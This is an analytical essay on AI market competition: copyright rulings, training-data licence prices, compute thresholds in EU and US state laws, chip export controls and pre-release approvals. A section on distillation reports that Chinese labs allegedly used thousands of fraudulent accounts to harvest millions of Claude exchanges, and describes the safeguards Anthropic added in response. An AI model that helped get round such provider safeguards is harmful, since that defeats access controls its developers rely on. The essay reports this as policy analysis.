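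A Munich court took a stricter view of training in November 2025, when the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could recite the lyrics of nine well-known German songs almost word for word. The court held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics, that the mining exception didn't cover those copies, and that the recited lyrics also infringed. On this reasoning, a developer's bill would depend on how much its model memorises and recites. Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from their training data, and recitation by filtering answers.

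### Britain without a decision

British law allows copying for computational analysis only for non-commercial research. A company that trains a commercial model in Britain on copyrighted works therefore needs licences, while one that trains abroad may not. Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, over millions of its photographs, but dropped its main training claim during the trial because it couldn't show that any training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court held that the model was not an infringing copy because it doesn't store the photographs, though Getty won permission to appeal on that point.

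The British government had proposed a copyright exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's. Only about 3% of those who answered its consultation supported this, and most wanted developers to need a licence in every case. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option. For now, the British rule mostly affects where developers train.

### What the deals pay

Developers have still signed dozens of licences in countries where they may not need them. "Reported" marks figures that come from press accounts rather than from the companies.

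| Buyer | Seller and date | Price | Length | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, Amazon, Google and Meta, separately | Shutterstock (images), from late 2022 | Reported: $25–50 million each at first | Undisclosed | No |
| Google | Reddit, early 2024 | Reported: about $60 million a year | Undisclosed | No, Reddit also licensed OpenAI |
| OpenAI | News Corp, May 2024 | Reported: over $250 million in total, partly in credits for OpenAI's products | Reported: 5 years | No, News Corp also licensed Meta |
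| Microsoft | Informa (academic publishing), May 2024 | Over $10 million at first, then yearly payments | To 2027 | No |
| Microsoft (reported) | HarperCollins, November 2024 | Reported: $5,000 a title | Reported: 3 years | Undisclosed |
| Mistral | Agence France-Presse, January 2025 | Undisclosed | Several years | Undisclosed |
| Amazon | *The New York Times*, May 2025 | Reported: $20–25 million a year | Several years | Undisclosed |
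| Udio | Universal Music, October 2025 | Undisclosed, part of a lawsuit settlement | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Suno | Warner Music, November 2025 | Undisclosed, part of a lawsuit settlement | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Meta | News Corp, March 2026 | Reported: up to $50 million a year | Reported: at least 3 years | No |

At these prices, a developer that licensed content from Reddit, News Corp and *The New York Times* would pay roughly $130 million a year. This overstates the cost of training data, because several of the deals cover more than training. Amazon can also show summaries and excerpts from *The New York Times* through Alexa, and OpenAI can display News Corp's journalism in ChatGPT. A buyer may care most about the daily supply of new articles, which it would need however its model was trained.

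Sellers of training data can have bargaining power without owning the copyright. Reddit's users own their posts, so Reddit can't easily sue for copyright infringement over them. Instead, it sells fast, reliable access to an enormous, constantly growing archive. When Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly scraping the site, it relied on its terms of use and on unfair competition law. A fair use ruling would not necessarily protect a developer against such claims.

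### Buyers, sellers and secrets

Most of the buyers are incumbents or very large technology companies. The main exception among developers of general-purpose models is Mistral, a French maker of open-weight and closed models. Its agreement with Agence France-Presse supplies news that its chatbot uses to answer questions. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation named Mistral, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that pay for a high-speed feed of Wikipedia. They are paying for the service, since Wikipedia's text is free to reuse. No Chinese maker of open-weight models has announced a deal with a Western publisher close in scale to OpenAI's.

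Startups have signed more licences in music, mostly after the record companies sued them. The major labels sued both Suno and Udio, which generate songs from written descriptions, over training. Universal's settlement with Udio came with a plan for a licensed service that keeps users' creations on its own platform. A startup in this position is much less able to refuse the price than an ordinary buyer, because it may need the settlement to stay in business.

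Public information is too limited to establish a market price. Wiley, an academic publisher, told investors in 2024 to expect $44 million from AI licences but did not name the buyers. Reddit disclosed before its stock market listing that its data contracts were worth $203 million in total over two to three years, but did not break that down by customer. Companies announce the deals that make them look good, and data brokers announce almost nothing, so the published deals are probably unrepresentative.

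Several of the undisclosed terms matter more for competition than the price. Outsiders usually can't tell how much of a fee pays for training and how much for display, or whether a seller has promised a buyer that no rival will get better terms. They also usually can't tell whether a developer can keep selling a model after the licence for its training data expires. If it can, an early buyer keeps the benefit after it stops paying, while a newcomer must pay whatever the seller charges by then.

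## Do paid data licences shut out new developers?

Licences could protect incumbents even if nobody intends them to. The case for thinking so rests on four claims:

1. Licensed data makes models better, and free data can't replace it.
2. A licence costs a small developer about as much as it costs a large one.
3. Sellers deal with only a few buyers.
4. Incumbents trained their early models on data that was free at the time, and some of them own platforms full of it.

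If all four are true, a newcomer has to accept a worse model or a much heavier burden than the firms it is competing with. Peukert, an economist writing in the online magazine *ProMarket*, broadly accepts them and expects a few large AI firms to end up buying from a few large publishers. (He discloses that two German collecting societies, VG WORT and GEMA, represent his rights.) Martens (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy*, thought strict copyright enforcement might push startups out of the market, but he considered the cost of computing the main obstacle to entry. Abbott and Marar, in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, doubt that data keeps anyone out of the market.

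Some of this disagreement is about the word "barrier". Abbott and Marar call an entry cost a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than they would be under a policy meant to fix it. Under that definition, a licence fee is an ordinary capital cost, like the cost of chips, and could deter most startups without being a barrier. The test for entrenchment is easier to meet, because the fee only has to make incumbents harder to displace.

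### Can free data replace licensed data?

Abbott and Marar point to collections that anyone can download for free. Common Crawl holds data from 50 billion web pages, LAION pairs 5.85 billion images with captions, and the Pile combines text from 22 sources. But much of the content in these collections is under copyright, so developers can use them in place of licensed text only where the law allows training without permission. Common Crawl is also becoming less comprehensive, because some large sites now block its crawler.

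Their better argument is that quality matters more than volume. They expect a facial recognition tool for a large American city to work better if it is trained on 100,000 varied faces than on a million of a single sex or race. A startup with a narrow product may therefore need only a small set of data. But a single company may own that data, as Ross found when it needed material like Westlaw's headnotes.

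Synthetic data, which models generate, is another substitute. Abbott and Marar cite cases in which image models trained on synthetic pictures beat models trained on larger sets of real ones. They accept that relying too much on synthetic data can make a model less accurate, a problem called model collapse. A newcomer would probably want good synthetic text from the strongest models, whose owners restrict training on their output.

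Losing a source harms a model only if the source holds rare material that its owner would withdraw. Universities and governments will keep publishing regardless of what AI developers do. A national newspaper that blocks crawlers still publishes for its subscribers, and is mostly bargaining for a better price. But a forum where audio engineers have traded advice for decades may close or lock its archive if chatbots answer its readers' questions, and few other sources hold the same detail. The forum can't afford lawyers, and no developer can negotiate with thousands of forums one by one. Private licensing therefore mostly pays the owners who were least likely to stop publishing.

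### A $300 million bundle

Suppose a developer needs a bundle of news, books, journals, music and forum posts that costs $300 million a year. This illustrative figure is more than twice what the Reddit, News Corp and *New York Times* deals would cost together. The large developer below has the revenue run rate that Anthropic reportedly reached in July 2026.

| | Large developer | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
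| Yearly revenue | $65 billion | $200 million |
| Flat fee of $300 million, as a share of revenue | 0.5% | 150% |
| Payment under a royalty of 0.46% of revenue | $299 million | $0.9 million |

Investors could cover the flat fee for a while. Abbott and Marar cite startups' fundraising as evidence that capital is available, noting that by March 2024 Cohere had raised $435 million and Mistral $553 million. The bundle alone would have used up Cohere's total in about 17 months and Mistral's in about 22.

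The fee matters much less when added to the cost of a frontier model. In the entry model, if a market would hold nine firms at an entry cost of $5 billion each, one year of the bundle adds 6% to that cost and leaves 8.7 firms. If a market would hold nine firms at an entry cost of $50 million each, the bundle makes entry seven times as expensive and leaves fewer than three. So a duty to buy the whole bundle would barely change the number of frontier developers but could remove most of the smaller developers, where future challengers are likely to start.

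In practice, though, developers can license only some of the available data, and sellers can charge different buyers different prices. An archive's owner can earn an extra $1 million by selling access to a startup at that price, provided the large buyers keep paying full price. A promise to a large buyer that nobody will get better terms could prevent such a sale. If the large buyer pays $60 million, the seller would have to cut that price to $1 million as well, turning a gain of $1 million into a loss of $58 million. Peukert also counts the work of negotiating, auditing and integrating a large archive, which requires specialists even when the licence is cheap.

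### Who can buy, and who has it already?

One text can train any number of models, so Abbott and Marar expect owners to want to sell licences to small firms as well as large ones. The known deals only partly fit this. None of the large deals is openly exclusive, but most of the buyers are very large companies. Peukert replies that volume discounts and early access can have much the same effect as exclusivity.

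Data owners have a much stronger reason to refuse a licence when they compete with the buyer. Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence, and several AI developers own platforms whose data rivals would like to train on. Radsch (2026), a director at the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, describes in *Layered Data, Layered Power* how these firms combine data collected by their own services with data they license, scrape and generate with their models. They can also set the terms on which others get access, and they learn from how people use their products. Google, for example, trains on YouTube, where users upload more than 500 hours of video every minute, and has told other companies that doing the same breaks its terms of service. X also restricts the use of its posts for training. Abbott and Marar say that anyone can scrape the public posts that Meta trains on, which may be technically possible,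 but a startup that did so might have to defend a lawsuit.

Radsch is probably right that Google's data is hard to match, but that data has not been enough to keep business customers. Google has lost more than half its share of business API spending in a year, and the two leaders own neither a dominant search engine nor an established social network.

As another sign of easy entry, Abbott and Marar note that by November 2024, 17 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4. This shows that newcomers could catch up while most developers treated web text as free. It is little evidence of whether they could do so under a licensing rule, which would make each of them pay for text that incumbents got for nothing.

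That head start lasts longer when data ages slowly. Peukert and his colleagues found in a field experiment that personalised news recommendations lost their whole advantage in clicks after a day and a half without fresh data on each reader. Training data for language models ages far more slowly, since most grammar, history and chemistry stays the same. An incumbent can also use a model it trained on free data to generate training material for the next one. If the law let it keep the old model, it could preserve part of its head start even after a licensing rule took effect.

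### Training on a rival's answers

A challenger could narrow that gap through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of the incumbent's more capable one. Distillation is a standard way to make small, cheap models, but Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build rival systems. *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

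Those exchanges were probably cheap. Assuming each produced 2,000 tokens at $25 per million tokens, the total would be $800,000, less than 0.3% of the $300 million bundle. Restrictions on distillation may therefore matter more to challengers than the price of newspaper licences.

The American crackdown began in April 2026, when a White House memo accused foreign entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026). A House committee had advanced a bill the day before. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to identify the companies responsible, publish a list of them, and consider adding them to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The president could also freeze their assets.

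In July the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials support small or authorised distillation but call large covert campaigns theft. The Treasury secretary said sanctions were "on the table". About a week earlier, Anthropic had asked for tighter export controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were catching up through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). An incumbent asking for a rule that costs its rivals more than itself fits Salop and Scheffman's theory, though Anthropic could also sincerely believe the security case.

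Much of the early evidence came from the companies that complained, but some now comes from elsewhere. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) describes how three US security agencies issued their own warning in September. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents that show developers training on American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways.

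Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had still not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. Later that month, Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* on a bill that would produce only guidance. So far the restrictions that have had a real effect are the companies' own. Zhou reports that Anthropic stopped customers from rewriting earlier parts of a conversation, cut the quotas of suspicious accounts and banned tens of thousands of them. The company said these steps reduced by 90 to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract.

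Safeguards against distillation seem to be slowing at least one challenger. The Chinese developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because of these safeguards, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same source expects new American limits on overseas computing to delay the model further, so the two effects will be hard to separate. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 instead, and says this much smaller model matches ones with three or four times as many parameters. If so, better engineering can make up for some of what the company lost.

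Measures against Chinese developers can also hurt American companies and their customers. Michigan Public's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) gives the example of the American startup behind Cursor, a coding tool, which built on an open model from Moonshot. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that they would raise hard questions for firms in this position and add screening work for cloud providers. A defence bill in the Senate would go further by barring the Pentagon from using models substantially derived from Chinese ones, including through distillation. Ordinary customers may also be affected slightly, since Anthropic warns that some software built on its models may need changes. American businesses would also have fewer cheap options. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that no American open-weight model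 competes with the Chinese ones on both price and performance.

Defenders of the crackdown on distillation reasonably argue that a company that spends billions on a model will invest less if rivals can copy its abilities for a few million. Anthropic adds that distilled models can inherit dangerous abilities without the safeguards. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) counters that Washington is attacking a technique the whole industry uses. Incumbents are also inconsistent, because they defend training on other people's books as fair use while forbidding others to train on their models' answers. The use of fake accounts to collect those answers is a real difference between the two cases, but a challenger that opened an honest account and paid for every answer would still break the terms.

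### Paying creators without closing the market

Copyright rules serve creators. Paying for a novel does nothing to stop a model from helping with a cyberattack, so the case for a licensing scheme has to rest on creators' income and the supply of new work. The main options compare as follows:

| Scheme | Effect on entry | Effect on creators' pay |
|---|---|---|
| Free use | Easiest for newcomers, though platforms can still block scraping or charge for access | Little or nothing for training |
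| Opt-out | Easy at first, then harder as valuable sites opt out | Only owners who opt out can charge |
| Private bargaining | Hardest for small firms, especially if large buyers have secured the best terms | Good for large publishers, little for small creators |
| Collective licence | One contract replaces many; the fee schedule decides whether small firms can afford it | Reaches small creators who join |
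| Statutory royalty | Every developer gets access; light on newcomers if the rate follows revenue | Reaches most creators, but they lose the right to refuse |

Abbott and Marar would keep private bargaining and let antitrust courts deal with exclusive contracts that harm competition. They warn that new rules would also bring fixed costs. Peukert thinks courts would act too late, since competition is hard to restore once a market has tipped towards one firm. He proposes a blanket licence to train on copyrighted web material, with a public body setting the fee and larger AI firms paying more. Collecting societies in the United States, Australia and Germany already offer voluntary licences for some uses of AI.

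A narrower scheme would offer a standard licence only for small sites that are likely to close and can't negotiate for themselves, and would let them leave for a better deal. The price would be hard to set, because sites would leave if it were too low and developers would go without the data if it were too high. A guaranteed payment might also tempt sites that are now open to lock their archives to qualify.

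A statutory royalty may disappoint creators. A 1% royalty on the latest annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI would raise about $1.3 billion a year, less than the one-time sum Anthropic agreed to pay for pirated books. Split evenly among ten million works, that is about $130 each per year. A higher rate would pay creators more and, because the royalty depends on sales, would still deter fewer newcomers than a flat fee.

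A royalty on revenue could raise almost nothing from a maker of open-weight models that millions of people use, so creators would probably demand a minimum fee. A $5 million minimum would take 2.5% of the challenger's revenue in the example but less than 0.01% of the large developer's, which would bring back part of the problem the royalty was meant to solve. Companies also count revenue differently, so at the same royalty rate Anthropic could owe more than OpenAI for an identical sale through a cloud provider. Lawmakers would have to define AI revenue themselves, and incumbents would have a strong reason to lobby over the definition.

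## Do compute thresholds catch incumbents or challengers?

A data licence makes developers pay to train, while a compute threshold mostly determines which developers have obligations when they release a model. The threshold's effect on competition therefore depends on whether it covers only the leading developers or small ones too.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the number of chips, times each chip's rated speed, times the share of that speed the run achieves (its utilisation), times the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second, for 90 days at 35% utilisation:

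10,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and below the 10^26 threshold in American state laws. The same chips would pass the EU threshold after 33 days and the American one after 331. Reaching 10^26 in 90 days would take about 37,000 chips. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, a reasonable assumption for chips of this speed, 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million and 10^26 about $159 million, before staff, data and failed experiments.

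Developers can also estimate training compute from the number of parameters and training tokens. If a model uses all its parameters on every token, training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens come to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither method is exact. At 50% utilisation, the 90-day run would come to 3.9 × 10^25. Chips also perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and the state laws count both the same way.

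The state laws count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold, so a developer can't stay under it by splitting training into stages. But the laws don't mention the compute that another company used to train a model whose answers the developer trained on. A model distilled this way can therefore fall below the threshold even if it performs nearly as well as one far above it.

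### Compute "and" revenue, or compute alone?

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some paperwork only below the threshold.

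American lawmakers set a threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP as a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting every company under the same control. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, also used 10^26, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

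New York's original RAISE Act applied to models that both used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's two tiers instead. The changes take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois uses the same tiers in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It takes effect on the same day, but many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

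Two proposals would combine the tests differently. The first is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that would bar states from adding their own duties on the same subjects. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The second is the *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June.

| Rule | Compute alone | Compute and money |
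|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP: full duties | No money test |
| California, New York and Illinois | Over 10^26: basic duties | Over 10^26 **and** over $500 million yearly revenue: full duties |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10^26: basic duties | Large: over 10^26 **and** over $50 million revenue **and** at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. Very large: over 10^26 **and** over $5 billion revenue **and** at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months |
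| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | No duties | Over 10^25 **and** either over $500 million yearly AI revenue **or** over $1 billion yearly AI research spending |

The basic duties in the state laws are light. A frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. A large developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments, and regularly tell the state about risks from using its models internally. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit.

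New York and Illinois fine only large developers for breaking these duties, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The FRONTIER Act would be harsher on small developers, since any frontier developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

The differences are easiest to see with made-up companies, all of which sell or plan to sell in Europe and the United States.

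| Developer | EU | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent: 5 × 10^26 FLOP, $65 billion revenue, $20 billion a year on AI | Covered | Large | Very large | Covered |
| Small challenger: 2.7 × 10^25, $200 million revenue, $300 million a year on AI | Covered | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Growing challenger: 1.2 × 10^26, $200 million revenue, $600 million a year on AI | Covered | Basic tier | Large | Outside |
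| Research lab with no sales yet: 2 × 10^26, $1.5 billion a year on AI | Covered once it releases a model | Basic tier | Basic tier | Covered |
| Bank that trains its own model: 1.2 × 10^26, $20 billion revenue but none from AI, $300 million a year on AI | Covered if it offers the model to others | Large | Basic tier | Outside |

Only the EU rule puts the small challenger and the incumbent in the same class. The state laws do the most to spare challengers, but they put the bank in the top tier because they count all revenue, not just revenue from AI. They would also count a large company's revenue toward a startup it controls.

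Under an "and" test, a research lab that raises billions and sells nothing keeps the lightest duties, even though its models could be as dangerous as anyone's. Anthropic's "or" test would cover it. There is a good safety argument for covering such a lab, but it is also the sort of challenger an incumbent has most reason to fear.

An earlier draft from the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill dropped that exemption from the basic tier.

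### How many models cross each line?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26, and forecast how many there would be by the end of 2028:

| Line | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |
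| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Not given | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 a year |

The forecast assumes that the total compute used for AI will grow about fourfold a year and that 30 to 40% of it will go to training models for release. It divides that compute among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models in each tenfold size range used roughly ten times as much compute in total as those in the range below. Each range therefore holds about the same number of models. As the largest training run grows, more ranges lie above a fixed threshold, so the number of models above it rises. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run always has one range above it, so the number stays steady.

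The research group Epoch AI also expects the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to grow from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030, and thinks this could make the threshold hard to use.

These are counts of models, though, and one incumbent may release a dozen. If the average developer had six models above 10^26, 81 models would mean 13 or 14 companies. Kumar and Manning also expected more developers to train at the largest scale, and named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as recent newcomers, although Microsoft had already hired most of Inflection's staff a year earlier. If the market keeps concentrating instead, the total could be lower and a larger share of the models would come from the leaders. The number above the lower threshold could also be well over the median, because the database leaves out many less notable models.

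Adding a financial test to a compute threshold greatly shortens the list of companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the developers Anthropic's proposal would cover.

### Cheaper chips lower the line

A fixed compute threshold gets cheaper to cross every year. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that chips become 1.65 times as efficient annually. The table below assumes that the rental price per chip stays the same and that the largest training run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP today and grows fourfold a year.

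| Years from now | Chip cost of 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 as a share of the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $159 million | 20% |
| 1 | $96 million | 5% |
| 3 | $35 million | 0.3% |
| 5 | $13 million | 0.02% |

After five years, crossing the American threshold would cost less than crossing the European one does today. A duty that costs $5 million (again only an illustration) would add 3% to the chip cost of crossing the American threshold today and 38% after five years. By then the threshold would mostly catch small companies, because the leaders would have passed it long before.

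New York's discarded cost test would have prevented this. On these assumptions, the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run falls below $100 million within a year, so the law would have stopped covering its developer. A revenue test also works well, since cheaper chips don't raise a startup's sales. But the $500 million threshold in the state laws doesn't rise with inflation, unlike the figure in Anthropic's proposal, and in a fast-growing market more challengers will reach it each year.

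A threshold set relative to the largest training run would track the leaders best, but a developer would need to know how much compute its rivals were using, which they often keep secret. California's law directs the officials who review its definitions to prefer ones that let a developer work out its status before training starts, and a relative threshold would make that difficult.

As smaller companies cross fixed compute thresholds, the state laws burden them less than the EU's rules do, since a small company that crosses 10^26 operations in California owes only the basic duties. The EU has no tier between ordinary general-purpose models and those with systemic risk, so its threshold of 10^25 operations most needs updating.

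Some compute thresholds are easier to update than others. The European Commission can move its threshold up or down. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would correct for cheaper chips, but not for better training methods that produce dangerous models with less compute. Anthropic expects that such methods may emerge, and suggests adding a threshold based on what a model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report behind SB 53, similarly recommends that lawmakers be able to replace the metric as well as adjust the number.

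### Stopping just short of the limit

Companies sometimes stay small to avoid a rule. The best-known evidence is from France, where many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found an unusually large number just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. They estimated that the rules worked like a 2.3% tax on labour and cost the economy about 3.4% of GDP if wages could not fall much, or 0.9% if they could. Some of the loss came from productive firms that would otherwise have grown.

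AI developers could do the same with compute and would probably lose little by it. A developer that planned a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could cut it by 5% and avoid the law, and its customers would hardly notice. Holding revenue under $500 million is much less attractive because the firm gives up sales, and its investors usually want it to grow as fast as possible. The FRONTIER Act's spending test would be hard to game by moving bills from December to January, since it covers the previous 36 months and is recalculated each month.

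Incumbents gain little when a challenger keeps a training run just under a compute threshold if the run would otherwise have been only slightly larger. They would gain more if a challenger decided not to build its next, much bigger model. That seems unlikely under the state laws, where developers that cross the threshold have only the basic duties until their revenue passes $500 million. It is more plausible in the EU. Kumar and Manning mention that the rules could make companies less willing to release models above the thresholds, but they don't estimate by how much.

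### Do the exemptions free startups?

Critics doubt that size limits protect small firms. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) argued that companies with large legal departments can cope with complicated state AI laws, while the burden shuts out startups with little capital. It told readers to consider why Anthropic was calling for regulation. Anthropic did support the laws in all three states, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

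Supporters of the FRONTIER Act answer that it covers only a handful of companies. One of their statements, collected by Capitol Releases, says that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". This is mostly right for the frontier laws. A startup with ten million dollars can't train a model above 10^26 FLOP at today's prices. Startups that build products on other companies' models are not covered either. In California and New York, a company is a frontier developer only if it used, or intends to use, that much compute itself, so it can adapt a huge open-weight model without taking on the original developer's duties. The EU's rules are less clear, and Kumar and Manning warn that they could apply to companies that modify a covered model.

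The objection is stronger for state AI laws as a whole. Many state AI laws that don't target frontier models have no compute or revenue threshold, so a startup may have to check dozens of them even if a frontier law exempts it.

A company can't displace Anthropic or OpenAI while staying under $500 million in revenue, so any serious challenger will eventually lose its exemption. By then it can afford to comply, because a $5 million duty would cost it 1% of its revenue, compared with 50% for a startup that earns $10 million. Illinois also gives a company that becomes a large developer 90 days to arrange its first audit.

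The fees that New York and Illinois charge large developers to administer their laws are a smaller worry. Each developer must pay a "pro rata" share of the costs, but neither law specifies whether the shares are based on revenue. If five developers split a $10 million bill equally, each would pay $2 million, which is 0.3% of revenue for a company with $600 million in revenue and 0.003% for one with $65 billion. Basing the shares on revenue would remove this difference.

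The American thresholds probably do little to entrench incumbents, and they may slightly help challengers by applying to the leaders first. The EU's threshold could do some harm if the Commission leaves it unchanged.

### Chip controls

The strictest limits on training compute come from export controls, not thresholds in safety laws. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. This reduces the number and speed of the chips available to Chinese developers, who have to make up the difference with better utilisation or longer runs. A developer that replaced 10,000 fast chips with the same number of chips half as fast would need 180 days instead of 90 to reach the same 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

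Chinese developers got around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this loophole. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, explains that exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

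Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, which makes the most popular open-weight models among American businesses, expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. The gap would double if those chips supplied about half of Moonshot's compute and nothing else changed, but the schedule also depends on data, staff and how well its engineers adapt. The sources have an interest in the outcome, and the rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

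These controls restrict developers by nationality instead of size, so they have the opposite effect of a well-designed threshold. American incumbents can still buy all the chips they can afford, while Chinese challengers must train with fewer. Doubling the release gap would also hurt customers, because a cheap model that arrives six months late has to compete with a newer generation. American makers of open-weight models might gain some of Moonshot's customers if they can match its price and performance.

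The government's reasons for the chip export controls are mainly military, and those reasons can justify the controls even if the controls also protect domestic companies. That protection could be short-lived, because the controls give Chinese labs a strong reason to use compute more efficiently and to buy Chinese chips. But of the compute rules now in force, the chip controls have the clearest potential to keep challengers behind, because they don't exempt challengers for being small.

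## Do tests and approvals before release favour established developers?

Compute thresholds determine which developers have duties when they release a model. Those duties range from posting a document online to waiting for an official's permission. Established developers can gain in more ways from a rule that can delay a product than from one that only costs money.

### From a published plan to a veto

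| Rule | Delay | Other ways it could favour incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | None | Takes staff time, which weighs more on a small firm |
| Pass an outside audit | None, unless release has to wait for the result | Qualified auditors are scarce, and incumbents can book them first |
| Wait for a fixed period | Known in advance | Costs most for a firm with nothing else on sale |
| Satisfy an official who can block release | Unknown | Rewards firms that know the officials and what they want |

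A safety plan is cheap for a newcomer, who doesn't need anyone's approval for it and can copy much of its structure from incumbents' published plans.

Probably few outside organisations understand frontier models, can keep them secure and have staff free to audit them. An incumbent can sign up for several years of audits, and its auditors will work faster each time because they already know the system. A newcomer at the back of the line loses sales if it has to wait for the result before releasing its model, but loses little if it can release the model during the audit.

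A fixed waiting period delays everybody, but an incumbent can keep selling its old model in the meantime. Suppose a developer with $65 billion in yearly revenue has a new model that would raise its sales by 10%. A 30-day wait costs it about $530 million in sales, or 0.8% of a year's revenue. A challenger with no other product loses 30 days of sales, about 8% of a year's. If it spends $300 million a year, it also needs about $25 million to cover its spending during the wait. The challenger loses less if its rivals' next models have to wait too, because its own model then stays competitive for longer.

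Giving officials the power to block releases adds uncertainty. If they block an established developer's new model, the company can still sell its older ones, while a startup may have nothing to sell. Investors will want compensation for that risk even if officials never use the power. Vague standards make the problem worse because they make it more valuable to know the officials personally.

Audits, waiting periods and approvals can all come with security requirements, such as protecting the model's parameters from spies or hiring people with clearance to see classified results. The costs of meeting these requirements are mostly fixed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts they would need, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder to comply.

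### The secret American framework

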